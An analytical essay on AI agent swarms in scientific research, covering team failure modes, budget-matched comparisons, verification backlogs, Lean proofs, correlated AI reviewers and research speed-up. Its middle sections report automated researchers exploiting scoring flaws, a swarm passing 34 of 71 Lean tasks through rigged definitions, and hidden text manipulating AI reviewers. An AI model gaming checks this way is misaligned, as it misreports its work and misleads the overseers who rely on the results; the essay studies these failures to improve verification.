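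The 14 types of failure fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty checks. Most of the common types don't require a team. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same 14 types, attributes 15.7% of failures to agents repeating a step and 11.8% to agents disobeying the task's instructions. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%, but the largest type in that group, at 13.2%, is an agent whose actions contradict its own reasoning. Withholding information from another agent accounts for only 0.8%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%.

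These figures probably understate communication problems, because an annotator can easily see that an agent has repeated a step but may not notice that it failed to mention something. Still, the figures suggest that many teams fail because their members are unreliable, and better messages between members won't fix that.

The systems in this collection shared an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Agents that each keep private information have other problems. One may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may delegate a task and then fail to use the result. Research agents from different laboratories would be in this position, since the laboratories are unlikely to share all their files.

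Discussion can also make a group's answer worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In one, an agent held a correct minority view and gave it up after its peers criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident estimate without checking what supported it. In a third, agents trying to reach a consensus drifted towards the middle of their initial estimates. A laboratory that saw only the final number could not tell that a better answer had been available. Keeping each agent's estimate from before the discussion would be a simple precaution.

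### Comparisons with equal budgets

A team usually uses more tokens, time or experiments than a single agent, so it can perform better for that reason alone. Shen and colleagues' March 2026 comparison of autoresearch systems shows how easily this happens.

One study compared a single agent with two kinds of team, using the models GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7. In one team, three subagents each proposed a change to the training code, and a coordinator tried to merge the changes that worked. In the other, three expert agents, specialising in model architecture, training settings and efficiency, took turns editing the same code before it was run. Each passed on its edits with a short explanation, and an engineer agent stepped in if the program crashed.

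With five-minute training runs, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the experts found three. But Shen and colleagues fixed the time per training run, not per round. The subagents could use four runs per round, three for their own proposals and one for the merged version, while the single agent had one. Over 50 rounds, the subagents could train for nearly 17 hours and the single agent for just over four. The experts also had one run per round, plus another after a crash, so they may have found at least as many improvements per run as the subagents.

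The two teams also failed differently. The subagents kept making similar small changes, at one point repeatedly shrinking the same part of the network. The experts made more varied changes and could combine several in one round, but their code broke more often because one expert's edit could conflict with another's code.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) is the most extensive attempt to hold budgets equal. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depending on the team, agents worked independently, reported to an orchestrator, debated with one another, or reported to an orchestrator and also had some direct contact with one another.

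| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%. That average hides the main result, which is how much the task matters.

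The financial questions are easy to split among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at the company's operations, and an orchestrator can then combine the findings. A single agent had to take these tasks one at a time and tended not to get far with any of them.

Crafting in Minecraft is a sequence of dependent steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do, but they still had to exchange messages about those steps.

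Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. But in their own results, a single agent's success rate isn't enough to predict whether a team will help. A single agent did almost equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet teams did much better than a single agent on the first and mostly worse on the second. On office tasks, a single agent was well above the threshold, and one kind of team still did slightly better. The statistical support for the rule is also weak, because the interaction between a single agent's success and the number of agents was no longer a firm result once the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

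The threshold comes from a statistical model that also accounts for how many tools a task needs and how much the agents communicate. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back, but those cases came from the same six sets of tasks. It predicted success rates poorly on a new kind of task, so a laboratory couldn't safely use it to plan a research project.

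The single agent and the teams may not have had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement had the same total, on average 4,800 tokens per attempt. Yet they report about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent as for the team with an orchestrator. Since the two succeeded almost equally often, the team may have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams that did worse than the single agent did so despite using more tokens, and some of the gain in financial analysis may come from the extra tokens.

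Even if the budgets were equal, they were tiny compared with those of a research project. Agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort wrote roughly 13 million tokens each on average. When three or four agents share 4,800 tokens, a few messages use up much of what each has for thinking. Separate context windows are one of the main reasons to use a team, but a single agent won't fill its window with so few tokens, so tasks this short can't show whether separate windows help.

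Agents working independently did worst on most of the tasks, but in this experiment the system joined their answers together without comparing them. Running many independent copies is useful when something can pick out the one good answer, such as Lean for a proof or a test score for a program. Without that, wrong answers go into the final result along with the right ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed models on the web-search task. Teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse with a mixture than with strong models alone. Debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model in the mixture. The test covered only 13 combinations, and several paired a strong model with a weak one, so it provides little evidence about mixing equally strong models with different weaknesses, which is where the benefit ought to be.

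Gains from teams have held up in two kinds of reasonably fair comparison. Teams did much better on financial questions with a supposedly equal token budget, and AutoScientists did better with an equal budget for experiments. Other gains are harder to attribute to teamwork, because Anthropic's nine researchers were not compared with a single agent and Shen and colleagues' subagents had more training time. Teams seem more likely to do better on an equal budget when the parts of a task don't depend on one another, a single agent still often fails, and combining the results takes little work.

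### A proof that divides well

Formalising a known proof has most of these features. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, and it draws on several areas of modern mathematics. Anthropic has used agents in parallel to formalise the proof by translating it into Lean.

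A long proof is made up of smaller results, called lemmas, many of which depend on earlier ones. The Minecraft task, where a team did badly, also had steps that depended on earlier ones. But in Lean, an agent can write down exactly what a lemma claims before anyone has proved it. Other agents can then use the lemma as if it were true, so they can start on the end of the proof before the beginning is finished.

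The agents also need to tell each other very little. An agent that uses a lemma needs its statement, but not its proof or the failed attempts that came before. Unlike most summaries, the statement contains everything the next step depends on. The agent also doesn't have to trust the one that proved the lemma, because Lean rejects a proof with a gap. Combining the parts takes little judgement, and a mistake in one proof can't spread unnoticed to the rest.

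The choice of definitions is harder to divide among agents. Mathematicians often have several ways to define the same object, and switch between them on paper without comment. In Lean, a lemma about one version doesn't automatically apply to another, so two agents that choose different versions can each write a correct proof that doesn't fit the other's, much like Yan's bird and background. An agent may also find halfway through that a lemma is false as stated, and then everything built on it has to change. It therefore makes sense for one agent or person to settle the main definitions and statements before the other agents start.

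## Checking what the agents produce

The Fermat project can accept as many proofs as its agents write, because Lean checks each one and nobody has to read it. Most research has no such checker. A laboratory can double its output by paying for twice as many agents, but it can't find twice as many experts in the field as quickly. It could also use agents for the checking, but that helps only if their verdicts can be trusted. Otherwise it builds up a review backlog of results that nobody has checked yet.

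### Fifty-three results and two researchers

Gusev and Bernal Neira, the Purdue researchers who stopped supervising their agents, had a backlog within weeks. The agents chose which problems to work on within a scope the researchers set. The narrowest scope was one topic, quantum interior-point methods, which would use quantum computers to solve optimisation problems. The widest was the whole field of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, the mathematics of problems that combine whole-number choices, such as how many pumps to build, with continuous quantities, such as the flow through a pipe.

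The prompt instructed the agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions, and to treat a publishable result as a milestone rather than a reason to stop. A fresh agent reviewed each result, and the agents had to correct any fault it found. Later prompts called for papers and for Lean proofs of whatever the agents thought worth proving. Five fresh reviewers read each stage of a paper until they found no major problem.

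Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything ran on one machine, and based on the logs, thousands of subagents appear to have taken part in total. The two researchers paid $800 a month for four subscriptions. They estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

The output came to about 1,700 pages. It contains 45 potential papers in five areas of theory, 22 of them complete drafts, and 8 proposals for catalyst experiments that nobody has run. A few drafts claim to settle published conjectures, but most claim smaller steps. One draft is about how large a heat reservoir must be for a standard approximation to hold. For a system of size *N*, earlier work had shown that a reservoir of around *N*² is enough, and the draft claims that the true scale is *N*^1.5. Ignoring constants, a system of size 10,000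 would need a reservoir of a million instead of a hundred million.

Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked part of the output and found no major scientific error. They have not yet compared the Lean statements with what the drafts claim. If each of the 53 items takes three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check them all. At pay-per-use prices, each item cost roughly $280 to produce. If a day of an expert's time costs $500, checking an item would cost $1,500.

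The experiment is much better evidence for the backlog than for the quality of the results. There would be a backlog even if half the results were worthless, because somebody would still have to check which ones were. But the two researchers don't report what share of the results they checked or how they chose it, so the unchecked part could be worse. They were judging their own experiment, and they admit that they are not the best researchers in these fields. They also acknowledge that their opinion of the output, that most of it is solid work of ordinary importance, is based on their own reading and not on any measurement. The experiment had no single-agent control, so it can't show that a swarm was necessary.

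### Scores that agents can game

Checking results with an evaluator takes the least work. A program that scores one result can score ten thousand, so it can keep up with almost any number of agents. But it measures only what its designers thought to measure, as Anthropic found when its automated researchers got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Adding agents makes this problem worse, because the chance that at least one attempt finds a loophole in the evaluator grows with the number of attempts. A large swarm will probably find one even if a single attempt rarely would. A fake result can also score higher than any honest one, and a system that keeps the highest-scoring result will then keep the fake. If the agents share a forum, others may copy it.

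An evaluator can also be wrong without anyone trying to fool it. The Purdue agents wrote software that calculates lower bounds for optimisation problems, meaning values that no solution can go below. Each bound came with a certificate, a file of evidence for a separate program to check. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. An agent later found that the checking program had failed to enforce some conditions and had let through tiny arithmetic errors. After the repair, 81 of the old bounds turned out to lack a valid certificate. That left 188, and a new run raised the total to 203. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that nobody has shown any of the rejected bounds to be false.

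It is encouraging that an agent caught this, but it did so by examining the checker, and nothing about the score suggested a need to. A laboratory that relies on an evaluator should therefore have someone try to break it before the swarm starts, and should judge the final results with a different evaluator that the agents have never been able to query.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it does this very reliably. The program that does the checking is deliberately small so that people can inspect it. If a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if that program is wrong, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

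The condition about unproved assumptions matters because Lean has a placeholder that lets a proof assume a step without proving it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they relied on this placeholder. This shortcut is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof.

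A shortcut in a definition is harder to catch. Suppose an agent has to prove Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If its file defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1, the proof is trivial, since 6 = 2 + 4, 8 = 2 + 6 and so on. Lean correctly accepts the proof because the statement is true under that definition, and the list of assumptions looks clean too. Anyone who reads the theorem without looking up the definition will think the agent has solved Goldbach's conjecture.

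*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, describes a similar case on a large scale. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that for 34 of 71 tasks in one research swarm, Lean accepted a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. One swarm can't show how common the problem is, but counting accepted proofs would have overstated this swarm's success by almost a factor of two, even if all the other proofs were sound.

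Honest mistakes can have the same effect. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true but useless, because there are no such primes. In a formalisation of part of kinetic theory, human reviewers caught a statement that was true only in this empty way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite, reports hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including conditions that nothing could meet.

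So somebody still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and compare them with the intended claim. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal case, because its statement is one line about whole numbers. A bad definition in the middle of the project might stop the agents from finishing, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false version of that line. The Navier–Stokes statement relies on definitions of smooth flows and forces, so there is more to get wrong. For the draft about heat reservoirs, Lean could show that the result follows from a model of the system, but it would take an experiment to test whether a real system behaves like the model.

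### How many reviewers a panel is worth

When no program can score or prove a result, a swarm relies mainly on other agents to review it. The more often these reviewers make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the result is correct.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. Averaging the votes of *n* independent judges reduces the variance, a measure of random error, to 1/*n* of a single judge's. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, it falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The panel is therefore worth

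*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If nine judges are worth two, then 1 + 8ρ must be 4.5, so ρ is about 0.44. Adding judges at that level of correlation achieves very little:

| Judges on the panel | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The nine-judge result that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent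 to two.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

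Mixing models seems to reduce this problem, but a laboratory shouldn't count models from two companies as two independent referees. In Kohli's test, two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results. Its ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

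These tests used short questions with fixed answers, and some of Kohli's models were already old. More importantly, a referee who finds an error in a proof can point to it, and the others can look. Research review therefore needn't be a vote, and one reviewer finding the error can be enough. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of errors, five reviewers catch 83% of them. Suppose instead that all the reviewers miss the same 40% of errors, and each independently catches half of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 30% overall, but five together catch only 58%, and fifty catch 60%.

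A few extra agent reviewers are worth having because they find real errors, as they did in the Purdue runs. But when they stop finding errors, the work may still contain some that none of them can detect. I would therefore act on a panel's specific objections much more readily than on its approval.

### A thousand agents and one dataset

Statistical research can go wrong even if every agent does its analysis perfectly. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* describes how agents can already search neuroscience's large open datasets for new findings in minutes. It warns that letting thousands of agents loose on one such dataset would probably lead to "industrial-scale p-hacking". P-hacking means trying analyses until one happens to look significant.

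Scientists commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time. If 1,000 agents each test a different idea and all the ideas are wrong, about 50 agents will still get a significant result. If each agent tries ten independent analyses and reports the best, its chance of getting at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so about 400 agents will report a false positive. Ten analyses of the same data overlap, so the real number would be lower, but still far above 50.

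Suppose 50 of the 1,000 ideas are right, and the test detects a real effect 80% of the time. The agents will then find 40 real effects and about 48 chance patterns, so more than half of their significant results will be false. A second agent that reruns the analyses won't catch these errors, because the same data will give the same answer.

The Transmitter suggests borrowing a remedy from machine-learning competitions, whose organisers release one dataset for exploration and keep another private for the final test. If the private data are as informative as the public data, the example works out like this:

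| Stage | Real effects | Chance patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 50 | 950 |
| Significant in the public data | 40 | about 48 |
| Significant again in the private data | 32 | about 2 |

Only about 7% of the surviving results are false, but eight more real effects are lost. Each idea can be tested on the private data only once, because agents that can revise and resubmit will eventually fit the chance patterns there too. The private data also must not share the public data's sources of error. If both halves come from one miscalibrated microscope, a false pattern can pass both tests.

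Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. For 1,000 tests, dividing 5% by 1,000 gives a threshold of 0.005% for each. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but misses many weak effects. It also requires a full count of the tests, and nobody knows how many analyses human researchers run but never report. A harness can record every analysis its agents run, so in this respect a swarm could be easier to check than a thousand separate laboratories.

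### When the check is an experiment

New data often have to come from a laboratory, which works more slowly than an agent. Google DeepMind describes agents as "conjecture machines" that make ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Tests in mathematics and computer science can often run on a computer, but biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and still at an early stage. Google DeepMind is investing in such laboratories, so it has an interest in this argument. Its leukaemia study does illustrate the point, though, because Co-Scientist proposed far more drugs than the team tested.

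Reading the output takes expertise too. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a theorem-proving system, expects mathematicians to suffer "proof indigestion".

Scientists who use AI as an everyday assistant also spend time checking its output. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, a figure that Gusev and Bernal Neira highlight. For somebody who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

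These are people's own estimates, in a survey led by a company that sells AI. They also suggest that checking takes up only part of the gain for most users, which is less alarming than the Purdue backlog. The difference probably comes from how people use the systems. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. Someone who makes one request at a time can decide after each answer whether it needs another look, but a swarm working through the night produces answers faster than anyone can make that decision.

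### Could agents review better than people?

One could reply that agents may become better reviewers than people, who often perform poorly. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, experimenters inserted errors or weaknesses into manuscripts, and peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of them. Training the reviewers helped little. Reviewers of the same manuscript also agree only weakly.

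Many published results also fail later tests. Large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Another team asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of 26%. Some of these failures come from missing files rather than wrong conclusions, but a referee who had tried to rerun the analysis would have noticed that files were missing. In mathematics, the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a widely used result in quantum information theory, was in print for thirteen years before anyone found the gap in its proof.

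The Transmitter argues that agents could become more rigorous than human referees because they have time to check all the data and code behind a paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. They also report that agents found and corrected every known error in the Purdue output before a person looked at it. But no person independently reviewed the same material, so nobody knows what the agents missed or whether a human referee would have caught it.

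Agents are worse at judging meaning than at finding technical faults. When they reviewed student projects, they reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Automated checkers with access to a program's logs found nearly all the failures planted by experimenters, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. In *MLReplicate* (2026), Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues report that human reviewers found invented or unsupported claims in manuscripts that had already passed automated review. Text hidden in a paper can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who collected these results, rightly point out that the results come from particular models and may not hold for later ones.

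People also seem to make more varied mistakes than the models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between four and six independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human majority decided what counted as correct, so a mistake that most people made would not be counted.

I think the reply is right about routine checks such as rerunning code, where agents already do work that human referees usually skip. Its claim about judging a whole argument is still a forecast. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose to settle the matter with audits, in which experts would check a random sample of the results that agents had approved, publish the error rate, and repeat the process whenever the model changed.

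Auditing a random sample doesn't take more work as the swarm grows. If experts check 100 randomly chosen results and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%, whether the agents produced 1,000 results or 100,000. At three days per result, though, those 100 checks would take one person well over a year. For the 53 items from Purdue, it would be quicker to check them all.

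An error rate that is acceptable for single results may also be too high for results that build on one another. If a conclusion depends on 20 earlier results, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 54%. A field could use agents and sampling to check most of its minor results, and have its experts check the results that many others depend on.

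## How much faster research becomes

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours, and together they may have put in as many hours as one agent would in a century. Even so, 10,000 agents may not produce a century of research every four days, because some steps in a project can't start until others have finished, and agents working at the same time often repeat each other's work. Computer science has a simple formula for the effect of the waiting, and economics has one for the effect of the repetition.

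### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much a computer gains from extra processors, and the same limit applies to agents. Suppose *N* agents can share a fraction *f* of a project equally, and the rest has to happen in order. The project then gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

For example, a project might take one agent 100 days, 90 of them spent on work that other agents could share. Sixty agents finish the shared part in a day and a half, so the whole project takes 11.5 days. With 10,000 agents the shared part takes 13 minutes, but the other ten days remain, so the extra 9,940 agents save only a day and a half.

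| Share of the project that divides | 10 agents | 60 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 38 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 57 | 909 |

These shares are illustrations, not estimates for real projects. But Anthropic has run into this limit in its own programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

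The law assumes the project stays the same size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, replied that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A laboratory with 10,000 agents could run a hundred projects at once with 100 agents on each. Each project would still take nearly 11 days, but the laboratory would finish a hundred in that time. So "faster" can mean a shorter wait for one answer or more answers per year. A patient who needs a treatment for a particular disease mainly cares about the wait.

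### The cost of duplicated work

A laboratory gets more answers per year only if its agents don't keep finding the same ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the output of new ideas rises with the number of researchers raised to the power λ. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output if λ is 1, but increases it by less if λ is below 1. The usual explanation for a λ below 1 is that some researchers duplicate one another's work.

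With λ = 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of agents, so doubling the output takes four times as many agents. Sixty agents produce about eight times as much as one, and 10,000 produce 100 times as much.

The value 0.5 is also only an illustration. For a swarm, λ probably depends on how the agents are organised. In Anthropic's experiment with nine automated researchers, the agents without separate starting directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, as one would expect when λ is low. Different starting directions, or a record of failed experiments that every agent reads, should raise λ.

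Speeding up each agent avoids the duplication penalty. Forethought's thought experiment replaces each employee with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. With λ = 0.5, the 30 copies count as only about 5.5, but their speed counts in full, so research output rises about 164-fold if experiments can keep up. The same amount of labour from 900 copies at normal speed would raise output only 30-fold.

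The two formulas can be combined to show what happens if duplication reduces 10,000 agents to the equivalent of 100. If 90% of a project can be divided among agents, the speed-up falls from 10 times to 9.2, because the steps that must be done in order already limited it. If 99% can be divided, the speed-up falls from 99 times to 50. Avoiding duplicated work therefore matters most in fields where nearly all the work can be done at once.

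### Theory, computing and the wet lab

The table below compares three imaginary projects that would each take one agent 100 days. Each requires ten days of thinking that has to happen in order, such as interpreting one result before choosing the next step. The other 90 days are spent either on thinking that can be divided among agents or on waiting for processes that agents can't speed up, such as the growth of a cell culture.

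| Days | Theory | Computational work | Wet-lab work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking that divides | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Thinking in order | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total with 10,000 agents** | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| **Total with one agent that thinks ten times as fast** | 10 | 37 | 64 |
| **Total with 10,000 agents that think ten times as fast** | 1 | 31 | 61 |

In theoretical work, an agent can go straight from one idea to the next, which helps explain why the most dramatic results of 2026 were in mathematics. According to Axios' *AI is changing math*, the mathematician Terence Tao expects his field to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Other researchers can build on or confirm a result without a laboratory. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that an independent proof by a different method has already reached the same bounds as Claude's zeta result. But people still have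 to check and understand the proofs, and there is a backlog of that work.

In computational work, agents have to wait for programs to run. Karpathy's autoresearch trains a model for five minutes per experiment, so a chain of 100 improvements, each building on the last, takes more than eight hours no matter how many agents are working. Training a leading language model takes far longer. Agents also compete for processors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A company whose processors are already busy gains little from agents that propose more experiments, unless those experiments are better.

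Wet-lab work, which involves cells, chemicals or living organisms, has the longest waits. If José Penadés and his team had had Co-Scientist's explanation on the first day of their project, they would still have needed experiments to test it. Trials in people also need volunteers, ethical approval and time for side effects to appear.

A swarm can save some of this time by planning experiments that run side by side. For example, a laboratory with enough equipment can test ten candidate drugs at once. This is harder when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If every experiment has four possible results, each leading to a different next experiment, a laboratory could in principle run all the possible experiments at once. Three rounds would then take 21 experiments instead of 3, and ten rounds about 350,000 instead of 10.

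A better agent could instead choose more informative experiments and so need fewer rounds. The table leaves this out, so it probably understates what a better lone agent would achieve.

Better single agents and larger swarms should therefore lead to different kinds of progress. If single agents improve, even ordinary projects should take less time, though waiting limits how much. If swarms grow, ordinary projects should speed up less, but researchers should solve more of the problems on which almost every individual attempt fails. Amdahl's law doesn't account for these additional solutions because it assumes that one agent would eventually have finished the project.

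### The country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The copies would run at the same time, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together.

He doesn't expect even this to transform the world overnight, and lists five things that could hold it back:

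- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very intelligent AI system could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
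- **Human constraints.** These include the legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expects AI systems to get around some of these limits over time. They might design cell models that replace certain animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

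In biology, he guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. A few researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so copies of the model could pursue many at once.

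The evidence for skill is weaker than it looks, because successful scientists also get more money and better students. The CRISPR example is also clearer in hindsight than it was in the 1980s, when nobody knew which of the many oddities of bacteria would prove useful. A swarm would have had to investigate a great many of them, but such a search becomes affordable when researchers cost little.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same average speed as a hundred in one, but ten years leave time for many rounds of experiments. To fit a century of progress into one year, everything that used to take a year would have to take less than four days. More copies of an AI can multiply the number of discoveries, but they can't speed up biological processes such as ageing in mice.

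But better ideas can shorten some of the waiting. Amodei points out that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, partly because they worked so well. A more capable AI scientist could therefore speed up testing by finding stronger drugs, while producing more mediocre candidates would not.

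### What the AI companies have measured

The best measurements of pace come from AI research, where companies have detailed records and many experiments run on computers. None comes from a trial in which one laboratory used a single agent and another used a swarm with the same budget.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work. It also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern claim concerns the system's abilities and isn't a measure of how much faster the company's research has become.

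Anthropic published a measure of how much research its models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where people do all the work, to AL5, where AI does. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records, and found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

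The share of the work that Claude does doesn't show how much faster research becomes. If Claude did the 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain would have to come from speeding up the rest, where people are still closely involved.

METR, which measures time horizons, looked at speed more directly. It spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Improvement was measured with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.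 METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall range for the speed-up was wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. The staff it interviewed said AI was helping mainly as an assistant. This fits the calculation from Anthropic's index, in which any large gain also came mainly from faster collaboration.

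Anthropic had about 30,000 agents and worked at roughly twice its earlier pace. This is evidence against the idea that agents speed up research in proportion to their number, but it doesn't test either formula. The agents presumably worked on many separate tasks rather than as one swarm. If better models also get harder to find, even keeping the old pace would have taken more research each year.

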